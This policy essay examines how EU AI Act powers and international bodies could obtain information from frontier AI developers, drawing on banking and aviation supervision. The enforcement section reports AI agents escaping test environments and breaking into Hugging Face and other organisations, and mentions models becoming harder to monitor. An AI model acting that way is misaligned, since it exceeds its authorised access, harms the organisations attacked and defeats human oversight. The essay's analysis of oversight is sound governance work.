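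The Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, even if the company is based outside the EU and trains, tests and hosts the model there. A company is a "provider" if it develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name. The definition in AI Act Documents' *Article 91* applies whether or not customers pay, so it includes companies that offer their models as free downloads.

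The Act places the heaviest duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", a category based mainly on a compute threshold. These companies must assess and reduce large-scale dangers. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists chemical and biological incidents, loss of control and cyber offence among these dangers. For models on the market before August 2025, full enforcement starts only in August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

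Under Article 54 of the EU AI Act, a provider based outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before it puts a general-purpose AI model on the market there. The representative checks that the provider has drawn up its technical documentation, keeps a copy for ten years and gives it to the AI Office on request. If the representative has reason to think the provider is breaking its obligations, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. Free, open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk.

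The representative gives officials an address in Europe and someone who must answer their letters. Officials can get little evidence from the representative, because it has to hold only the documentation. The training logs, model weights and engineers usually stay at headquarters.

### Demanding documents and testing models

Article 91 lets the Commission demand the documentation that providers must keep and "any additional information" it needs to assess compliance, by a deadline the Commission sets. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company, according to RGPD's *Article 91*. A panel of independent scientists can also ask the Commission to request information the panel needs for its own work.

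The AI Office can request "any additional information" only to check compliance with the EU AI Act. Unlike a bank supervisor, it would have to connect its questions to a legal duty, which is difficult when officials don't yet know what they are looking for.

Under Article 92, the AI Office can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can do so when the documents don't settle whether a company has complied, or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials demand access to the source code, the model weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model, as well as the means to inspect and change the system's state while they use it. Their access can match that of the company's own employees.

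The Commission can also make the company switch off any logging that would record what the testers did. Otherwise, the company could see the test questions and train its model to pass them. When the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider their contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. This requirement may rule out some of the best evaluators, who often work for the developers.

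In April, the technology industry association CCIA Europe (2026) asked for "significant improvements" to the draft of these rules. The final version entered into force on 10 August, according to AI Act Documents' *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

On paper, the AI Office now has far stronger rights than AISI or CAISI. Under the Act's provisions on general-purpose models, officials can demand every document about a failed test, but they cannot search a developer's offices or make an engineer answer questions in person.

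Article 78 protects the information the AI Office collects. Officials and experts must keep trade secrets and source code confidential, and may request only what they strictly need. The Commission can share confidential information with regulators in non-EU countries, but only under an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. Since the provision refers to countries' regulators, the law might need to change before the AI Office could share such information with a new international agency.

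### A fine of 1.2 billion euros

*Article 101* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's main rules, fails to comply with a request for information, gives an incomplete or misleading answer, or refuses access for an evaluation. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

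For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the ceiling is €1.2 billion, because 3% of its turnover is more than the fixed amount of €15 million. The fixed amount sets the ceiling only for companies with a turnover below €500 million.

The company first receives the Commission's preliminary findings and has at least 21 days to answer them. It can then challenge any fine in the Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

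The maximum fine equals about 11 days of this company's turnover. Suppose an honest answer to the AI Office would delay a launch and cost the company a month's sales, or roughly €3.3 billion. The maximum fine would be smaller, although the comparison is rough because a fine comes straight out of profit, while some of the delayed sales would still be made later. If the company thought it had a one in four chance of getting caught, the expected fine would be at most €300 million.

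Regulators also tend to fine well below the ceiling. In 2023 Ireland's data protection regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion under the EU's privacy law, a record at the time. This was about 1% of Meta's turnover, and the law allowed up to 4%. Article 101 of the AI Act mentions periodic penalty payments but sets no rate for them, so a company that delays its response may not owe more each day.

Losing the European market would hurt the company more, costing it €10 billion a year if Europe accounted for a quarter of its turnover. The Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before it opens proceedings if it finds an apparent breach and a risk of serious damage. But this would also harm European businesses that had built products on the model, and they would soon complain to the Commission.

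The fine is probably enough to make a large company answer information requests carefully, but it is a weak deterrent against hiding a test result that could get a flagship model withdrawn.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, just after two companies disclosed break-ins by their AI systems. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic then revealed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. Both companies had briefed the Commission by 31 July, according to The Financial Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

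Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, under the heading "Simple request for information". Mätzler, whose firm acts as a representative for model providers, describes supervision before August as very cooperative. The AI Office has also opened a whistleblower tool and a complaints channel, so it does not have to rely entirely on what companies send.

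In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, described officials' questions about how companies would stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access outside evaluators get, and how companies monitor models after release. Companies have a legal duty to answer, but Euractiv reported that they risk a fine for not answering only after the Commission has sent a second request. EU competition law works similarly, with a formal decision following an unanswered simple request.

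Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reports that more than 30 companies received requests about safety or copyright. The Commission did not name them at first. In October Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms were among the recipients, according to dpa's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient, according to Euronews as cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

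According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions on 6 November. It asked how many incidents had happened, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and security since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the companies had been reporting incidents but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that the companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. If so, even a truthful company could give the AI Office an incomplete answer.

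Both companies have replied, but the Commission has not published the answers. By early December it had not announced any model evaluation or fine. A spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. Unnamed sources told Bloomberg that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings in December or January.

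A fine could take much longer. Under a different EU law, the Digital Services Act, the Commission sent the social network X its first request for information in October 2023 and opened proceedings that December. It fined X €120 million two years later. A frontier developer would probably replace the model in question several times over a similar period.

### Models that nobody in Europe can buy

The incidents happened during testing, so the European Commission's first big case under the AI Act may depend on whether the Act covers testing. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised this question in October, and Constantin reports that lawyers think testing falls under the Act's research exemption.

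They have a good argument. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out prototypes not yet released.

The Commission's best answer is probably Article 55, which requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. On this reading, a provider that runs a dangerous test in a badly isolated environment has failed to manage risk. Bloomberg's sources similarly said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

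The outcome may depend on which model escaped. If the company was already selling the model in Europe, the Commission can argue that Article 55 applied throughout. If the model was an unreleased successor, the company can argue that it was not yet that model's provider, even though it was the provider of the previous one.

Using a model internally is different from testing it. Article 2 has another exemption, for systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research, which Kwon and Casper read narrowly. A company would find it hard to claim this exemption for a model that also writes its commercial software. Even so, the Act would apply only to internal use in the EU.

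A developer that sold nothing in Europe would escape the AI Office altogether, even if its agents broke into a European hospital.

### Evidence abroad and companies' own statements

The Commission can order a provider to hand over documents stored anywhere, but it cannot itself retrieve them from a server in Oregon or Beijing. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it and collect from the company's European assets, but American courts generally don't enforce foreign fines.

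A company's home state may also forbid disclosure. China's Data Security Law of 2021 bars organisations from giving foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies data stored in China without official approval. If Chinese officials decided that the AI Office was such a body, Chinese firms that received its requests could be penalised in China for answering and in the EU for refusing. Auditors of Chinese companies were in this position for years.

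When a company answers an information request, the AI Office still has to decide whether to believe the answer. In November, three organisations (The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain) sent an open letter on this subject to the European Council, which brings together the EU's heads of government. Two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, including Stuart Russell, joined them. According to Uuk, they argued that the Act's most demanding obligations rest on providers' own declarations. They wanted the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute use and evaluation results, and to follow its information requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary.

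The criticism fairly describes the first four months, when the Commission sent questions and read the replies. It applies less to the Act, since Article 92 would let officials test a model to check a company's claims about it. But to check a version the company has since changed, officials need logs the company chose to keep and someone who can tell whether any are missing. A penalty for misleading answers won't deter a company that expects not to be caught.

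### The American objection

President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. In a February 2025 memorandum, the White House threatened tariffs in response to foreign fines and regulations that burden American companies. When Trump made a similar threat that August, the European Commission replied that the EU has a sovereign right to regulate economic activity on its territory, and that its digital rules apply regardless of a company's nationality.

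The charge that the AI Act singles out American companies is weak. Any rule for the most capable models will fall mainly on American companies because they make most of those models. Chinese firms also received binding requests. The United States uses its own laws to reach abroad too. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can compel technology companies under US jurisdiction to produce data they store in other countries.

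The objection is stronger on territory. The Commission's reply works well for a chatbot sold in Berlin but less well for a test in California of a model that no European has bought, unless the test does damage in Europe. This may be one reason the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic where in the EU the incidents had effects.

The Act intrudes less on the rest of the world if companies can easily comply for Europe alone. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, review two views on whether they can. One is that a company can sell the same model everywhere and write fuller documentation only for its European customers, which costs little. The other is that the safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice apply to the model itself, which would be expensive to customise for each market, so companies that sign the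 Code would follow it worldwide.

For information rights, the first view seems closer to the truth. A company can send the AI Office a risk assessment without changing anything it sells in Texas. This weakens the complaint that the EU is regulating Americans at home, but it also means other countries gain little from the EU's powers, since the company does not have to send them the assessment.

The AI Office could also lose its rights in practice if the Commission became too nervous to use them. Schwab and colleagues cite the analyst Anton Leicht's view that enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile, and that American officials treat control over domestic AI development as a strategic necessity. Those officials could deter enforcement without changing the AI Act, for example through a tariff on European cars, which could cost the EU far more than a €1.2 billion fine would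 bring in.

If several large markets imposed the same duty, it would be harder to retaliate against them or leave them. Schwab and colleagues mapped 20 jurisdictions that have no frontier developer and found that only the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers. Only 22% of the relevant provisions were in binding law. Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding obligations in the sample, but leaving either market would cost a developer much less than leaving Europe.

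## Supervising developers directly or through national regulators

A central authority with legal rights over developers could collect information from them directly. It could also have national regulators collect the information and pass it on, which is called hub-and-spokes supervision. Under a third option, jurisdictional certification, it would audit how well each state regulates developers and would never see a company's records.

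Suppose a model tries to break out of its test environment while the developer's staff are testing it. What the international authority learns about the attempt depends on whether it supervises the developer directly or through a national regulator.

| Route | What reaches the authority | What could keep the test from it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct supervision | The test logs, if it asks for them | The company hides them, or the home state forbids disclosure |
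| Hub-and-spokes supervision | Whatever the national regulator found and sent on | The company hides them, or the regulator doesn't look or doesn't report |
| Jurisdictional certification | Evidence that the home state requires such tests and can enforce the requirement | The authority never asks for company records |

Direct and hub-and-spokes supervision overlap in practice. Euro area banking supervision combines them and has run long enough for auditors to find its weaknesses.

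### Who supervises a euro-area bank

Each euro-area country supervised its own banks until November 2014, when the European Central Bank (ECB) took charge under the Single Supervisory Mechanism. The ECB directly supervises "significant" banks, usually those with more than €30 billion in assets. A smaller bank can also qualify, for example if it is one of the three largest in its country or has received a European bailout.

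At the time of a 2023 official audit, the ECB directly supervised 110 banks in 21 countries, which held about 82% of the system's banking assets, according to Paperjam. National supervisors oversee several thousand smaller banks, although the ECB has overall responsibility for those too, as the National Audit Office of Finland explains. The ECB can take over the supervision of any smaller bank, which gives national supervisors a reason to supervise well.

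A 2013 EU regulation lets the ECB demand whatever information it needs from a bank, the bank's employees and the firms to which the bank outsources work, and none of them can refuse on grounds of professional secrecy. ECB staff can copy records, ask employees to explain them in person and inspect the premises. A bank that defies an ECB decision can be fined up to 10% of its annual turnover. These powers go well beyond those of the EU's AI Office.

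Even so, the ECB needs national officials. If a bank obstructs an investigation, the national supervisor must help the ECB enter the bank's premises. The largest banks send routine financial data first to the national supervisor, which checks it and forwards it to the ECB.

Centralisation did bring information to light. Before the ECB took over banking supervision, it led a review of 130 banks' loans and other assets, using the same definitions in every country. The review found the banks had overvalued their assets by about €48 billion, and it added €136 billion to their reported stock of bad loans. Some of that increase came from the stricter common definition rather than concealment, but without a common definition nobody could compare bad loans across countries. Evaluations of AI models have the same problem today because they also lack common definitions.

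*The architecture of supervision* (2019), an ECB working paper, lists further benefits. A central supervisor with common rules and data has less of an information disadvantage, and banks have fewer chances to move business to the most lenient supervisor. The ECB is itself a central supervisor, but the point about lenient supervisors is hard to dispute. An AI developer would be similarly tempted to run its riskiest tests wherever supervision is most lenient.

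### What the auditors found

For each significant bank, the ECB runs a joint supervisory team that combines its own staff with staff from the national supervisors. An ECB employee leads the team, usually from a different country than the bank. The national members know the local language, law and people, and the ECB has access to the information they receive.

The European Court of Auditors examined this arrangement in *Single Supervisory Mechanism* (2016) and found that the ECB depended too heavily on people it did not employ. National authorities appointed much of the staff, so the ECB had too little control over the membership and skills of the supervision and inspection teams, according to Mondaq's *European Court of Auditors special report on Single Supervisory Mechanism*. Too few ECB employees took part in on-site inspections. National supervisors also sent too few people to the inspection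 teams, as Central Banking's *Auditors’ report notes staffing and governance issues at ECB arm* reported. OBLB Editors (2016), in *Special Report on the Single Supervisory Mechanism*, wrote that the ECB had overall responsibility but insufficient control.

Seven years later, nine of 22 national supervisors were still falling short in staffing the joint teams, according to Cyprus Mail's *Audit finds holes in ECB's management of bank credit risk* (2023). The ECB had decided not to increase its own headcount.

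National resistance may explain some of this, but a supervisor with a tight budget would behave in much the same way, and the audits don't show that anyone refused to hand over a file. That makes the finding more worrying for an AI authority, because a national regulator could weaken supervision without refusing anything. It could send two people when the authority had asked for five and cite a shortage of machine learning experts, which would probably be real.

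The ECB's own auditors said they could only partially complete one assessment because the ECB had withheld many documents they considered necessary, according to Public Finance Focus' *Auditors claim ECB held back information for review of banking oversight*. The ECB replied that the auditors didn't need them. A frontier developer could give an AI authority the same answer, and the authority could give it to its own auditors.

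### When a local supervisor stops looking

Besides staff shortages, another difficulty is that a national supervisor may have less reason to look for problems once somebody else decides what to do about them. *Supervisory Incentives in a Banking Union* (Carletti, Dell'Ariccia and Marquez, 2017) models this mathematically.

In their model, banks tend to take too much risk because their owners don't bear all the losses if a bank fails. A local supervisor chooses how much effort to put into inspection. More effort gives it a better chance of discovering how risky a bank's investments are, but each further improvement in that chance takes more effort than the last. The supervisor can intervene only if it has found evidence. Intervention also has downsides, such as damage to the supervisor's reputation or the loss of a national champion.

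Under centralisation, the local supervisor still inspects banks and truthfully reports what it finds, but a central supervisor decides whether to intervene. The central supervisor is tougher, either because it loses less by intervening or because it cares more about the damage from a bank failure. For some banks, the local supervisor would now rather not find evidence, because the central supervisor would then intervene against its wishes.

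A toy calculation with invented numbers shows the effect. Let *e* be a national regulator's effort, measured as its chance of discovering that a model is dangerous. Acting on a discovery is worth *v* to the regulator, and the effort costs *c* × *e*²/2. Per unit of extra effort, the regulator gains *v* and incurs a cost of *c* × *e*, so it increases its effort until the two are equal, at *e* = *v*/*c*.

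- When the regulator decides for itself, *v* is 0.8 and *c* is 1, so its effort is 0.8.
- When a central authority decides, it will sometimes halt a model that the regulator would have allowed. This cuts *v* to 0.5, while *c* is still 1, so effort falls to 0.5.

Out of ten dangerous models, the regulator would find eight on average if it were in charge, and five if the authority were.

A central authority that makes five discoveries may still do more good than a national regulator that makes eight. If the authority acts on every discovery, it stops five models, whereas the regulator would have stopped only four if it had acted on half of its discoveries. But if the regulator would have acted on three quarters of them, it would have stopped six, and central control makes things worse.

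Carletti and colleagues' full model also includes an effect that pushes inspection effort back up. When the central supervisor sets a tougher standard, some banks that used to comply find it too costly and risk being caught instead. The local supervisor then has more offenders to catch, including some that it wants to catch. If the two supervisors disagree only slightly, this effect dominates, and centralisation leads to more inspection and safer banks. If they disagree a lot, the local supervisor makes less effort to inspect, and banks can take more risk than before despite the tougher standard.

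In one numerical example, intervention costs the local supervisor about twice as much as it costs the centre. Centralisation cuts the chance of a successful inspection from 4.1% to 1.5%, and the share of banks that ignore the standard rises from 9% to 35%. That is the best of the example's three outcomes. In the worst, the local supervisor makes no effort and the banks behave as though nobody supervised them, so the centre would do better to return the decisions to the local supervisor.

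States would probably disagree widely over frontier AI. If an authority halted an AI model, the home state would lose revenue and perhaps a strategic advantage, while most other states would mainly benefit from the lower risk. Under the theoretical model, a tough central authority that relies on national inspectors is poorly suited to these conditions.

The model fits governments imperfectly because it assumes that a local supervisor values information only as a basis for intervention. A government also has military and intelligence reasons to find out what a frontier AI system can do, so it may keep inspecting whatever the authority does with the results. The model also assumes, optimistically, that the local supervisor reports truthfully. An American or Chinese regulator might inspect thoroughly but pass on very little, leaving the authority about as uninformed as if no inspection had taken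 place.

Carletti and colleagues mention some remedies that banking supervisors already use. Joint teams let central staff see how hard the local staff are working. In the United States, federal and state supervisors inspect state-chartered banks in alternate years, so neither depends entirely on the other's work.

In the model, national regulators make less effort because the centre can intervene. An AI authority could therefore leave decisions about individual AI models to the home state and keep only the right to know. The national regulator would then have less reason to avoid finding problems. But a lenient home state could let a dangerous AI model keep running, and the authority could do little except warn other governments.

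What companies disclose also depends on who is asking. *Optimal Supervisory Architecture and Financial Integration in a Banking Union* (2017) presents a model in which local supervisors are more lenient than a central one, but banks have less incentive to hide information from them. Involving both can then work best, with a larger role for the central supervisor when a bank's troubles would do more damage abroad. The same seems plausible for AI. An engineer might tell a familiar national official about a worrying test result, but keep quiet in front of an international inspector who could end the project. The damage from a frontier model could also easily fall abroad, which is a reason to give an international supervisor a substantial role.

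### Certifying states instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify states for compliance with minimum standards of oversight. This jurisdictional certification avoids the problem of reluctant informants because the organization would not request the information they might withhold. The proposal excludes military AI on the grounds that agreement there would take much longer. Two of the paper's twelve co-authors worked at Microsoft.

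The standards could require each state to license three things:

- Frontier models trained with more than a set amount of compute. The paper gives 10^24 FLOP as an example, which is low by current standards. Before training, the developer would tell its national regulator about the data, the training method and the hardware.
- Companies that train models above a compute threshold. To get a licence, a company would have to show that its systems were secure and that it had followed the rules in the past.
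- Data centres above a certain size, for example 1,000 specialised chips. They could not sell computing power to unlicensed developers, and they would have to report customers who were training frontier models.

The organisation would then assess whether a state had passed the necessary laws and could reliably enforce them. Trager and colleagues want it to look at results as well as laws, an approach they borrow from the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international rules against money laundering and grades countries on 11 outcomes.

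States would enforce the system through trade. Certified states would refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified states, and they could also stop exporting AI chips to those states. A state might have to write these restrictions into its own law to be certified. Trager and colleagues favor this requirement because it would make the restrictions the default. Punishing a country usually takes political effort, so governments tend to leave it to each other. If the restrictions were already law, a government would have to make an effort to avoid imposing them. But they concede that if a few large markets left, others might follow, and the arrangement might not survive.

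Import restrictions would be hard to apply. A customs officer can check where a car was assembled, but not which AI system helped design its brakes. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods, and expect export controls to need further development. Belfield's version of certification avoids this problem by relying on chips.

The best argument for certification is that it helps protect technical secrets. Trager and colleagues think that if an international body examined the most advanced companies, their secrets would probably spread, because a serious safety check requires a close look at how developers build their systems. Under certification, those secrets stay with the home state's regulator. States would still have to share some knowledge. To set a sensible compute threshold, for instance, the international body would need to know roughly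 how efficient the latest algorithms are. A state could recommend a threshold without giving its reasons, but it might not persuade other states.

Certification would still allow some direct supervision. A state that couldn't afford its own AI regulator could ask the organisation to monitor companies on its territory, while the state imposed any penalties. This could suit a small country that hosts large data centres, but would not suit the United States or China, which Trager and colleagues expect to build their own regulators.

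So the organisation might certify a home state without learning what its companies had built. This matters less if an audit of a regulator accurately predicts what it will catch, which decades of audits in aviation have tested.

### What aviation audits catch and miss

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, has audited those states' oversight of aviation safety since 1999. National regulators such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), not ICAO, license airlines and inspect aircraft.

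ICAO's auditors work from a list of several hundred questions in eight areas, including legislation, pilot licensing and accident investigation. The state first assesses itself and supplies evidence. Auditors may then visit, interview officials and look through a sample of files. Between visits, ICAO can require a state to answer questions about its safety oversight.

The main score is the percentage of applicable questions that a state answers to the auditors' satisfaction. The world average was a little under 70% in the early 2020s. If the auditors think a state may be unable to oversee its airlines, airports or aircraft properly, ICAO can also declare a "Significant Safety Concern".

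ICAO cannot punish anyone, but large aviation markets act on its standards. The FAA assesses foreign regulators itself and can bar a country's airlines from the United States if the regulator doesn't meet those standards. China and the EU have related policies. After ICAO's auditors found serious problems in Thailand in 2015, Japan and South Korea blocked new charter flights by Thai airlines, and the FAA downgraded the country later that year. ICAO lifted its safety concern in 2017.

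An audit can also lead to outside help. After ICAO audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train officials, and France, the UK and Singapore donated courses. Kyrgyzstan resolved the safety concern, and Trager and colleagues cite the case. The audits work well on states that want to improve or whose airlines need access to foreign airports.

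ICAO audits are much less useful for finding out what a regulator has missed. In 2020 Pakistan's aviation minister announced that 262 of the country's 860 pilots had dubious licences, many of them because someone else had sat their exams. Officials later reduced the number. A domestic inquiry found the problem, not an ICAO audit. A country can have proper exam rules, and receive a satisfactory audit score for them, while candidates cheat.

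The Boeing 737 MAX case is closer to frontier AI because it involved a leading company and a highly respected home regulator. The United States scores well above the world average in ICAO's audits, but the FAA still approved the aircraft, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. A congressional investigation found that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA, and that the FAA had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees. ICAO's auditors could have examined the FAA's procedures for months without learning about the flight control software that caused the crashes.

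An AI organisation that certified the United States might make the same mistake with more at stake. Its auditors could confirm that a regulator had a good law, an adequate budget and capable staff, and still not know that a company had left a bad test result out of its report.

Trade pressure also works differently in AI. Thailand needed access to other countries' airports more than those countries needed Thai airlines. With frontier AI, the states that most need checking are the ones that supply everyone else. Few governments would ban all products involving American AI because the United States had failed an audit, particularly if it could respond by withholding chips.

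### One central body or several overlapping ones

All three routes assume a single central authority, but there may well be several. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review, counted 49 proposals for new AI institutions and listed the choice between centralised and decentralised designs as an open question.

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) examines the history of trade, environmental and other international bodies, and finds that neither a central body nor separate bodies are better in general. A central body has more political weight. For example, negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with World Trade Organization rules. Separate bodies can work against each other. The treaty that protects the ozone layer encouraged manufacturers to switch to hydrofluorocarbons, which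 turned out to be potent greenhouse gases, and governments took decades to fix the contradiction.

A single body would also cost less. Every separate institution needs its own machine learning experts, who are scarce, and poorer countries and civil society groups can't afford to attend every institution's meetings.

Central bodies, however, take a long time to create. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree to cut tariffs by 26%, while the trade round that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months. A central body may also adapt badly, and companies that want to influence it need to lobby in only one place. Cihon and colleagues warn that a badly designed central body could be worse than fragmentation, because it would stand in the way of anything better.

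When there are several international bodies, companies and governments can choose among them, and they tend to do so to their own advantage. Cihon and colleagues note that leading AI companies joined an expert group at the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, but did not seem to give the same priority to the UN's forum on internet governance. If disclosure to any one overseer were enough, a developer would presumably choose the least demanding one.

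Some overlap between regulators is valuable, particularly for information rights. A developer that gives two regulators different accounts of the same model risks being caught if they share what they were told. Regulators can also correct each other's mistakes. After the second 737 MAX crash, China's regulator grounded the aircraft two days before the FAA did. If the FAA had been the world's only aviation regulator, the planes would have kept flying for longer.

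Overlap helps only if the overseers can compare the information they hold, which requires permission to share it and a common format. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, suggests copying the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards for national supervisors to apply. The United States, the EU, the UK and others would each have a coordinator to collect reports on the models that developers use internally. The coordinators would use a shared reporting format and recognise each other's work. Mehta proposes starting with a voluntary pilot.

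A shared format would be useful under any of the three routes, and governments could agree on one without creating a new institution. But it would not show whether a coordinator had checked thoroughly enough. The Basel Committee had common standards before 2014, yet the ECB's review still found €136 billion of bad loans that banks had not reported as such.

Cihon and colleagues recommended watching whether the existing bodies would fill the gaps before building a central one. Nearly seven years later, many more international bodies exist, but only the EU has compulsory powers. By that test, fragmentation has not worked for information rights, although this doesn't prove that a central body would.

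### Which route suits a handful of developers

The ECB directly supervises 110 large banks. An AI authority would have only a handful of developers to oversee, so their number would not prevent direct supervision. Assigning 15 supervisors to each of eight developers would take only 120 people, though the authority would struggle to recruit them at public-sector salaries.

Direct supervision is the better choice when the home state and the rest of the world disagree about how much risk to accept, because a national regulator would then have good reasons not to investigate developers or not to share what it finds. But the same disagreement makes the home state less likely to accept direct supervision. Governments ceded supervisory powers to the ECB during a crisis that threatened all of them. Direct supervision also requires an authority that home states trust with their companies' secrets.

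Hub-and-spokes supervision works better when the home state already has a capable regulator with its own information rights, and broadly agrees with the authority about when to intervene. If they disagree, the arrangement can still work if the authority only gathers information and leaves intervention to the home state. The authority should have its own people on the inspection teams from the start, and enough of them to notice when the national staff are not trying. In the United States, the arrangement would first need a federal law, because CAISI's testing is voluntary and an authority that relied on it would also be unable to compel developers to cooperate.

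Certification makes the most sense where many states each have little frontier development and all need foreign chips or markets. Countries that host data centres fit that description better than the developers' home states do. Certification could also be a fallback for a home state that refuses to let any company information leave the country, since an audit of its regulator would be better than nothing.

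An authority can use different routes in different countries. It could place joint teams at the developers in the two or three home states and certify the countries where those developers rent servers. Country B in the earlier example, where the company only rented servers, would then have a reason to start asking its data centre operators who their customers are.

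## What developers must report, and when

Whichever route an authority uses, it must decide what developers have to report and by when. It can combine routine reports, notices of specific events such as break-ins, and questions like those the European Commission sent this autumn.

Routine reports, event notices and official requests for information can each fail. A quarterly summary can be too vague to use, a company can decide that an event didn't require a notice, and officials can't ask good questions about work they have never heard of. But they also support each other, because routine reports give officials something to ask about, and the answers may reveal that the company should have sent a notice and didn't.

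### What to ask for at each stage

| Stage | Routine report | Event notice | A question worth asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned training run | Runs planned for the next six months, with expected compute | A run that will cross a threshold | What should this model be able to do that the last one couldn't? |
| Computing sites | Large clusters, owned or rented | A move of training to another country | Which jobs ran on these chips in March? |
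| Capability tests | Results of agreed tests | A result above a danger threshold | What do the raw results show, including abandoned runs? |
| Internal deployment | What each model does and which systems it can reach | Permission for a model to change code or start training runs | Which version were staff using on 4 July? |
| Safeguards | The controls in place | A control that failed or that staff switched off | Who can remove the controls? |
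| Release | Documentation of the version on sale | A release date, or a major later change | How does this version differ from the one you tested? |
| Incidents | Totals, including near misses | Each serious incident | Who knew, and when? |

The EU already gets some warning of large training runs. Article 52 of the AI Act requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the EU's compute threshold, and a provider can learn this before training starts.

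The United States briefly had something similar. In early 2024 some developers began giving the Commerce Department safety test results before releasing their models, according to Axios' *Commerce Department starts requiring AI model operators to report key security data* (2024). The department relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. Industry groups complained that government review would slow innovation. Later that year the department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports on training planned for the next six months, but it had not finalised the rule when President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

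Current law is weakest on internal deployment, and several recent proposals focus on it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, 2026). In November, a panel of experts advising California's governor recommended that developers disclose how much computing they devote to automating AI development (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). Dario Amodei's outline for legislation, published on 30 November, would require a risk assessment before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026). He also suggested that companies might wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to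 build its successor.

The California panel's figure would be the easiest of these for officials to use, since they could compare it between companies and from one quarter to the next. But it could also mislead them, because a model might need very little computing power to suggest a change that makes its successor much more capable.

### Compute thresholds

Developers can estimate how much compute a training run will take before it starts, when there is no model to test yet, so compute is a convenient trigger for early duties. The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. The American threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP. It appeared in the 2023 executive order that Trump revoked, and is now in California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Senate's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation bill.

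Suppose a company trains a model on 20,000 chips, each with a theoretical peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, about the same as Nvidia's H100. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume they achieve 40% of that speed.

- 20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 8 × 10^18 FLOP per second
- 10^26 ÷ (8 × 10^18) = 12.5 million seconds, or about 145 days

The same chips would reach the EU's threshold in just over two weeks.

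The 2023 order also required reports on any site capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. These 20,000 chips have a combined peak of 2 × 10^19, a fifth of that threshold, so the order would have required a report on the training run but not on the site.

The difference between the two thresholds affects companies just behind the leaders. Schwab and colleagues note that, on published estimates, Mistral AI and Cohere fall below 10^26 FLOP, so neither counts as a frontier developer under California's definition. Some of their models could still exceed the European threshold.

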